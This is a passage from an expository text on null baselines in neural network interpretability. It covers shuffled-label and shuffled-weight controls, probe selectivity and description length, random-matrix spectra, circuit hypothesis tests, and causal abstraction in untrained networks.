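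A structure that appears with both real and shuffled labels could therefore come from memorization, as well as from the inputs, the architecture or the optimizer. If it appears only with the real labels, the relationship between inputs and labels matters somehow, but memorizing the shuffled labels might have destroyed a structure that would otherwise have been there.

### How memorizing differs from learning

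In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks from 100 different starting points, each for a single pass through the data. With real labels, the networks classified some images correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time, presumably because the easy ones fit patterns that many images share. With random labels, the images differed much less in difficulty, but still by more than chance would explain, so these networks made some use of shared patterns. When Arpit and colleagues replaced the images with noise, the remaining differences looked like chance.

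They also measured how often a tiny change to an image could change a network's answer. This happened more often after training on random labels, which suggests that the networks had learned more complicated boundaries between categories. When only some of the labels were random, the networks reached their best accuracy on new images before they fitted the random labels. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, slowed memorization with little harm to learning from real labels.

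A shuffled-label network therefore differs from the original in more than the missing relationship between inputs and labels, because memorizing is harder and may require more units or more training. A researcher can match the number of training steps or the final training accuracy, but often not both. Using the same training settings for both networks can also be a problem. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, AlexNet could fit random CIFAR-10 labels only without weight decay. Keeping weight decay would produce a baseline that had failed to memorize, and removing it would change the optimizer as well as the labels.

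The baseline should also include several shuffled-label networks, because they vary more than networks trained on real labels. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) concludes that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) reports that networks that generalize have more similar deep layers than networks that memorize, although early layers are equally similar in both groups. *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (2026) compared 20 training runs in each condition and found that the runs with shuffled labels followed separate paths and often finished in isolated places.

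### What networks learn about their inputs from random labels

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, found that the principal components of the first layer's weights come to line up with those of the data, which are the main directions in which the inputs vary.

They proved this for inputs that follow a bell curve, using a symmetry argument. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently around zero, with x₁ varying more widely. Flipping the sign of every x₁ leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. It also leaves their relationship to the labels unchanged, because the labels are random. If the initial weights favour no direction, a unit is as likely to finish training with weights (−w₁, w₂) as with (w₁, w₂). The average of w₁ × w₂ must then be zero, so the principal components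 of the weights lie along the same two axes as those of the data.

Real labels could break this symmetry, for instance if an input were a cat only when x₁ and x₂ were both positive. But Maennel and colleagues found the same alignment in networks trained on real photos with real labels. They attribute this to the fact that each first-layer unit receives only a small patch, such as 3 × 3 pixels, which contains almost no information about the label. A researcher who compared these networks only with untrained ones, whose weights favour no direction, could correctly conclude that training had produced the alignment, but might wrongly infer that object recognition depended on it.

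The alignment can still be useful. Maennel and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 photos with random labels and then on 25,000 different photos. It learned the second set faster than a network starting from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random, though its final accuracy on new photos with real labels was lower. The head start remained after they rescaled the weights to their initial size, so larger weights didn't explain it.

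Calculating initial weights from the statistics of the photos, without any labels, reproduced much of this benefit. After 100 steps of training on real labels, a small network with three layers set up this way had a test accuracy of 40%, against 31% from an ordinary random start. Copying the three layers from a network trained on random labels gave the same accuracy as calculating them.

With a different initialization scale and number of random categories, the first round of training slowed the second. Many units in the later layers had become so specialized that they stopped responding to new photos. Random labels can therefore produce useful structure in the early layers and harmful structure in the later layers of the same kind of network.

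### Shuffled-label networks as baselines

In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared image classifiers trained on real labels, classifiers trained on random labels, and random features, which are the activations of units with random weights. They used a measure called information imbalance. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour in one network's activations, then ranked that neighbour by its distance from the image in a second network's activations. The imbalance is the average rank multiplied by 2/N, where N is the number of images. For 2,000 images, an average rank of 10 gives an imbalance of 0.01, which means the first network's activations predict the second's very well. If the networks are unrelated, the average rank is about 1,000 and the imbalance is about 1.

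In networks with far more weights than they needed, random features and activations learned from real labels predicted each other well. Activations from networks trained on random labels contained less information than random features, which suggests that memorization destroyed information available before training. A researcher who compared only real and shuffled labels would find a clear difference but might credit the real labels with creating it. Adding random features as a second baseline can separate these two explanations.

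*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) includes a measure that stays high without learning. The measure estimates how much a network's division of its inputs into groups reveals about their true categories. For one small network, it was 1.949 bits after training on the real labels and 1.411 bits after training on shuffled ones, so 72% of the score remained. The categories occupied separate regions of the input space, and any sufficiently fine division of that space will partly match them. The shuffled networks reached only about 20% training accuracy, so they had not memorized their labels and are a good check on whether the score requires learning, but a poor guide to the effects of memorization.

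Memorization can also create structure. In *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026), fitting arbitrary labels produced relationships between pairs of categories where none had existed, but only in the deepest stage of the network. Other evidence on where networks memorize is mixed. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites some studies that locate memorization in the last layers and others that find the units responsible spread across the whole network.

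Some researchers retrain on shuffled labels to check a network's predictions instead of its structure. *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) describes a network that predicted people's scores on a mental rotation test from brain scans. When retrained on shuffled scores, the network fitted the training data but failed on new people. The paper presents this as confirmation that the original predictions reflected real anatomical signal and not an artifact. But shuffling breaks the link between the scores and everything else, including confounds. If most high scorers had been scanned on the same machine, a network that recognized the machine would also have succeeded with the real scores and failed with the shuffled ones.

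There seems to be no published count of how often researchers use shuffled-label networks as a baseline for internal structure. Some do, but the examples from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve small networks. The main list of nulls in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes random weights and partly trained checkpoints, but not retraining on shuffled labels. Training time may be one reason, since reaching a p-value of 0.05 with the Monte Carlo formula takes at least 19 shuffled networks, each of which takes about as long to train as the original.

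### Control tasks

Shuffling a probe's labels is much cheaper, because the network itself stays the same. A probe on an untrained network can do well by identifying words, and Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can memorize them. For parts of speech, the procedure is:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that each tag is about as common as in the real data.
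2. Label each occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the context. Every "walk" might be a number, for example, and every "the" a verb.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and measure its accuracy on new sentences.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using a standard collection of tagged English sentences:

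| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 percentage points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the arbitrary ones, so its extra capacity mainly helped it memorize. Its control accuracy of 92.8% shows that it could have memorized words when it learned the real tags, but doesn't show that it did.

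Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on the first and barely more than the 96.3% on an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word embeddings. But its selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there must rely more on information that ELMo computes from context.

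Every occurrence of a word must get the same random tag. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the term "control task" more loosely, for labels shuffled example by example. Such labels follow no rule that applies to new examples, so any probe will do badly on them. The hypothetical probe that reached 94% by giving each word its usual tag would score only about 25% on tags shuffled occurrence by occurrence, a gap of 69 points even though the probe uses no context. On a control task of Hewitt and Liang's kind, it would score nearly 100% for words it had seen, and the gap would disappear.

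Researchers can adapt the idea to other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so position alone can't explain their success.

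### Objections to selectivity

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its method trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, which made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The control tags are random, but they depend on the word's identity, which the activations contain. Control accuracy therefore reflects both how easily the word can be recovered from the activations and how much the probe can memorize.

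This makes differences in selectivity between networks or layers hard to interpret. The second layer of ELMo could be more selective because it represents grammar better or only because it represents individual words less clearly. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. They may, but a linear probe on the untrained layer also had a selectivity of 20.6, so a fairly high value doesn't require training.

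*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proposes changing the activations instead of the labels. One version replaces each word's activations with an embedding that ignores context and measures how much information about the tags is lost. This addresses the contribution of context more directly than selectivity does. The two kinds of control may still lead to the same choice of probe, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds their randomized versions equivalent for that purpose.

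### Description length

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how hard it was to reach. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difficulty as the fewest bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels when both have the activations but only she has the labels. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. At p = 0.9 this is 0.15 bits, while sending one of 45 tags without a probe takes 5.5.

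Bob starts without a trained probe, so the total has to include the bits needed for him to obtain one. In online coding, Alice sends a small first batch of labels without a probe. She and Bob then both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next batch, and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The description length is the total number of bits, and it is short if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few examples. A second version, variational coding, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

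Voita and Titov applied both versions to ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The lengths below are for online coding, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control task | Length, real tags | Length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

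With word embeddings as input, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. The embeddings don't include context, so they don't show whether a particular "walk" is a noun or a verb, whereas a word's random tag is always the same. The real tags are still easier to learn, probably because similar words tend to share them, while a probe must learn each random tag separately. Variational coding removed unneeded units from the probe, leaving 33 and 49 in its two hidden layers for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

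Voita and Titov repeated the comparison at the word embeddings with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. They treat accuracy as wrong in those eight cases. But the embeddings do determine the control tags more completely, so the two results may both be correct, as measurements of different things. Description length is the better measure of how regular the relationship is, and because it is more stable across probe designs, researchers have less freedom to pick a design that gives the answer they want.

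The two versions of the code usually agree, but they disagreed on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. For ELMo's second layer, variational coding gave a slightly shorter length with random weights than with trained ones (54.3 against 56.8), whereas online coding gave a shorter length with trained weights (55 against 65). A short description also doesn't show that the network uses the property, since the probe makes all the predictions.

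Both approaches remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task for parts of speech, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description-length probes.

### Permuting labels in a significance test

The third use of shuffling is an ordinary permutation test. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) uses one to test probes on models of brain-wave recordings. A probe that distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people scored 0.836. Over 100 shuffles of the diagnoses, with a new probe each time, the average score was 0.503 and none reached 0.836 (p = 0.0099). A probe that distinguished Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia scored 0.670, but nine of the 100 shuffles scored at least as high (p = 0.099).

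In the first of these tests, each person contributed many short stretches of recording, and the researchers gave all of a person's stretches the same shuffled diagnosis. Shuffling the diagnoses stretch by stretch would have treated the stretches as independent, but recordings from one person resemble one another. The shuffled probes' scores would then probably have varied too little, making the real score look more exceptional than it was. Biologists face the same problem with neighbouring sites in DNA because those sites share a genealogy.

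A shuffle can rule out an alternative explanation only if it preserves the property behind that explanation. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) describes tests of whether a model's activations reflect which genes regulate one another. Genes that are active in the same cells might have similar activations whether or not one regulates the other. One null therefore shuffles the labels only among pairs of genes with similar levels of shared activity and similar numbers of connections. A result that beats an unrestricted shuffle but not this one gives no evidence that the model represents regulation beyond what those two properties explain.

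## Shuffled weights, random spectra and circuits found in random networks

A researcher can shuffle a trained network's weights within each layer instead of shuffling its labels. The shuffled copies provide a null for claims about how training has organized the network, such as the claim that training forms modules, which are groups of units connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network.

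### Modules in trained and shuffled networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in image classifiers. They treated each connection as an edge whose strength is the absolute value of its weight, and used an algorithm to divide the units into 12 groups. They scored the division by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = the sum, over the 12 groups, of (strength of edges leaving the group) / (strength of all edges attached to its units)

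An edge inside a group counts twice in the denominator, once for each end. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. If the groups were equal in size and unrelated to the edges, about 11/12 of each group's edge strength would go to other groups, and the n-cut would be 11. But the algorithm searches for a good division and can usually find one with a lower n-cut by chance. Untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4.

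*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) points out that multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't affect the n-cut, so larger weights alone can't explain a fall in n-cut during training. But training also makes some weights much larger than others, and a few very strong edges can create groups wherever they lie. To control for this, Filan and colleagues made 50 shuffled copies of each network and divided each copy into groups afresh. A network whose n-cut is lower than that of all 50 copies has a p-value of 1/51, or about 0.02, by the Monte Carlo formula.

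The table shows their results for handwritten digits, with five networks per row. An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, and an L2 penalty adds their squares. Pruning sets small weights to zero during extra training, until 90% of the weights are zero.

| Training | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
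| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Standard, then pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, then pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, then pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty, then pruning | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of the standard networks by 1.14 and that of their shuffled copies by 0.98, so most of the apparent gain in modularity comes from having fewer connections. Dropout had a larger effect on the arrangement of the weights, tripling the gap between the pruned networks and their shuffled copies from 0.30 to 0.90. This is surprising because dropout discourages units from relying on a few inputs, and so might be expected to spread connections out.

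Networks trained with an L1 penalty and no pruning were more modular than untrained networks but much less modular than copies of themselves with shuffled weights, so the choice of null reverses the conclusion. An L1 penalty pushes most weights towards zero, and a network with few strong edges tends to fall into separate pieces if those edges are placed at random.

Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of edge strength that leaves a group. After dropout and pruning, this share was 70%, against 77% in the shuffles, so most of the edge strength in even these modules went to other groups. A much smaller difference can still be significant. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, dozens of standard deviations below its shuffles' average of 4.185, but the share of edge strength leaving a group differed by only half a percentage point. All six large photo classifiers that Filan and colleagues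 tested had p-values of 0.02 or less. But none of 40 small pruned convolutional networks, which slide the same filters across an image, had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles.

Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels to test whether gradient descent creates modules regardless of what a network learns. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and, after pruning, were no more modular than copies with shuffled weights. With 3,000 images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorized every label, and all were more modular than their shuffled copies, by about the same margin as networks trained on real digits. Modules therefore developed when the networks fitted their data, even though the labels had no real relationship to the images.

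Modularity may also depend on whether a task has separable parts. In one experiment, each image contained two digits side by side, and the label was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process each half separately before combining them. After pruning, these networks were more modular than their shuffled versions by 0.72, compared with 0.11 when the two digits were always the same and the label was that digit.

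None of this shows that low loss requires a particular degree of modularity, because networks with very different organization can do the same task about equally well. Filan and colleagues assigned units to ten groups at random before training and strengthened the initial connections within each group. After training and pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 5.75 and a test accuracy of 98.3%, compared with 8.88 and 98.4% for ordinary networks.

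### The spectrum of a random weight matrix

Mathematicians have already derived the null for some properties of a weight matrix, so these don't require shuffled copies. Suppose a layer has M inputs and N outputs, with N ≥ M, so that its weights form an N × M matrix W. The spectrum is the M eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies its input along M perpendicular directions.

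If the weights are independent random numbers with a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and the matrix is large, nearly all the eigenvalues lie between

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

Within that range, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the density of eigenvalues at λ as

N√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²Mλ)

For a matrix with 4,000 rows, 1,000 columns and a variance of 1, the eigenvalues range from 0.25 to 2.25. The largest is therefore nine times the smallest, even though the weights contain no pattern. The null spectrum is far from flat, as is the neutral site-frequency spectrum.

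A learned pattern can produce an eigenvalue outside this range. Suppose training adds a pattern along one direction to the random weights. If the pattern alone would have an eigenvalue of 2, the combined matrix has an outlier at about 3.4. But if the pattern's eigenvalue would be below 0.5, random-matrix theory predicts no outlier. A spectrum that fits the law is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned nothing.

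Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney compared trained networks with this law in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In smaller and older networks, most eigenvalues fitted the law and a few were larger than it predicts. Larger networks such as AlexNet and Inception had heavy-tailed spectra, in which the number of eigenvalues falls slowly as their size increases, roughly following a power law, with no clear upper edge.

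A heavy tail rules out the Marchenko–Pastur null, but that null combines several assumptions. A single weight 100 times the typical size, anywhere in the example matrix, would produce an outlier at about 3.9. Many independent weights drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution could produce a heavy-tailed spectrum in the same way. Shuffling the matrix would test this explanation. If the tail survived, the sizes of the weights alone would account for it.

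If the tail disappeared, training might still have produced it for reasons unrelated to the task. Martin and Mahoney could move a small network from a nearly random spectrum to a heavy-tailed one by using smaller batches of training examples. A network with one weight suggests how batch size can matter. If it learns to predict y as wx from one example at a time, each step changes w to

(1 − ηx²)w + ηxy

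With a learning rate η of 0.1, an example with x = 1 multiplies the old weight by 0.9, while one with x = 5 multiplies it by −1.5. Most steps shrink the weight, but a run of unusual examples can make it very large, which gives its long-run distribution a heavy tail. Large batches make such growth rarer because they average x² over many examples. This calculation covers a single weight, not a whole spectrum, but it shows that training noise can create a heavy tail that the task doesn't require.

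Martin and Mahoney later used heavy tails to predict trends in accuracy across pretrained networks. The tails may therefore help judge a network, but they could accompany accuracy without being necessary for it. A more direct test would be to train networks to the same loss with different batch sizes. If their tails differed, the loss wouldn't explain the difference.

### Testing a circuit against random circuits

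Claims about circuits are more specific than claims about modules or spectra, because they identify which components perform a task. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed tests for such claims. They described a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the input, the output, the MLP layers and the attention heads, which move information between tokens. A circuit is a subset of the graph's edges.

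To run a circuit alone, they replaced the activations on the other edges with those from a similar input that lacked the crucial information. One task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Changing 1973 to 1901 keeps the sentence's form but removes the need for a number above 73. A circuit is faithful if its performance stays close to the full model's.

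| Test | Null hypothesis | Result that favours the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the model about half the time (40% to 60%) | Null not rejected |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the rest of the network performs in a way unrelated to the full model | Null not rejected |
| Minimality | Removing an edge matters more than removing a randomly added one at least 90% of the time | Null not rejected for any edge |
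| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | Null rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more harm than removing at most 90% of random circuits | Null rejected |

Two circuits that programmers had built into networks by hand passed the first three tests. None of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers passed all three. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, passed independence and minimality. A circuit for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for predicting later years and indirect objects (such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to") failed all three.

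Despite these failures, the later-year and indirect-object circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. To pass at the 0.05 threshold, a candidate has to beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits. Yet Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit, and about 20% of the indirect-object one, with little loss of faithfulness. Beating random circuits is therefore weak evidence that every part of a circuit is needed.

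In the necessity test of the same two circuits, removing the whole model oddly did less harm than removing the circuit alone. This happened when Shi and colleagues substituted activations from another sentence but not when they set the removed activations to zero, so a circuit's apparent importance can depend on how researchers remove it.

Passing any of the first three tests means failing to reject a null, which can also happen because the test has low power. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a real failure.

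### Several explanations can beat the same null

In the two-unit network from *Dead Salmons*, where the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, explanations based on either unit alone can beat a random network. They make different predictions when a researcher changes a unit directly:

| Intervention | Actual Y | Predicted from A alone | Predicted from B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input is 1, A switched off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
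| Input is 1, B switched off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input is 1, both switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input is 0, A switched on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input is 0, B switched on | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only an explanation that includes both units fits all five rows. A researcher who switched off one unit at a time might conclude that neither mattered. Biologists face the same problem with duplicated genes, where losing either copy may do no harm because the other still works.

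Even a tiny network can have tens of thousands of competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units as logical operations, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 labellings per circuit that were consistent with the units' activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

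They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that behaved like each algorithm's internal variables. A unit counted as a match only if changing it always had the effect expected from the algorithm. Even with this causal test, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

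Some of these explanations describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network, a difference that may not matter to someone who wants to know how the network computes XOR. The task also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so it provides little evidence for choosing between explanations. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four operations. Méloux and colleagues accept that having many explanations may be harmless if the aim is to predict or control a network, but a claim to have found *the* mechanism needs a stricter test.

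### Matching algorithms to random networks

All the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied had learned their tasks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found that a similar causal test could succeed on networks that had learned nothing. The test looks for a causal abstraction, which is a match between a network's internal states and the variables of a simpler algorithm. For indirect objects, their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A gave it to" or "A and B … B gave it to". The procedure is:

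1. Run the network on two sentences and record the activations in one layer.
2. Use an adjustable, reversible function, the alignment map, to convert these activations into new coordinates.
3. Copy the coordinates assigned to the algorithm's variable from the second sentence to the first, convert back, and finish the run.
4. Check whether the network gives the name that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

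Gradient descent adjusts the alignment map to make the last step succeed as often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of new sentence pairs on which that step succeeds.

With a sufficiently flexible map, this accuracy reached 100% in untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. On another task, which asks whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, the accuracy exceeded 80% in an untrained network, compared with about 50% for guessing. The untrained networks couldn't perform either task. The map had learned from the correct answers which changes to the activations would produce the right output, so the map was probably doing much of the computation.

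Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network. The most important conditions are that each layer gives different inputs different activations, that some activations in each layer can produce any desired output, and that the network solves the task. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table, assigning the algorithm's values to activations one by one. Untrained networks don't meet the last condition, so the evidence about them comes only from experiments. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent will find the map, and for one algorithm on the equality task, even the flexible map scored only about 50%.

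One response is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't compute much. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. But this restriction is right only if the network represents the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks have done so. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they can contribute some of the answer.

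Researchers can also test the map on names that were not used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues did this, accuracy was low. A map that works only for familiar names is poor evidence that the network represents the structure of the sentence. Researchers could combine these checks by fitting equally flexible maps to trained and untrained networks and comparing their accuracy on new names.

### Training only the embeddings

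An untrained network may also be able to do more than its outputs suggest. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, left the attention and MLP layers of small transformers at their random initial values. They trained only the embeddings of tokens and positions, and the final layer, which turns activations into predictions. These are the median test accuracies over ten runs, with the number of activations per token in brackets:

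| Task | Random layers (1,024) | Random layers (16) | Fully trained (1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Finding the value that followed a marker earlier in a sequence | 100% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

The remainder task tested the network on number pairs absent from training, so memorizing answers couldn't explain the result. When only the final layer was trained, accuracy on that task was 48% for pairs in the training set but 0.4% for new ones. Zhong and Andreas explain the successes by subspace selection, in which the trained embeddings steer the activations into a small set of directions where the random layers already perform the required computation. A wide network has many more directions to choose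 from.

The networks with random middle layers also contained structures that researchers had described in fully trained networks. On the marker task, attention heads formed a pattern like an induction circuit's. On the remainder task, the embeddings arranged the numbers in circles. Finding these structures in a trained transformer is therefore weak evidence that training had to change its middle layers. It is still evidence that training mattered, because the embeddings were trained. For the remainder task, the embeddings and final layer had about 400,000 adjustable parameters.

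Embedding-only training thus provides a null between a fully random network and a fully trained one. It is most useful for testing claims about what the middle layers learned, but it doesn't reproduce all the abilities of a fully trained network. On a task of memorizing arbitrary associations, transformers trained this way stored 0.4 bits per trainable parameter, against 2.9 for fully trained ones. When trained on simple stories, they wrote grammatical but largely nonsensical text, and needed to be much wider to match the loss of fully trained models.

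*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) removes even the trained embeddings. It proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, which predicts by averaging known answers, with more weight on those from similar examples. An untrained network's abilities therefore depend partly on how freely a researcher may choose its inputs, so a fair baseline should allow the same freedom for trained and untrained networks.
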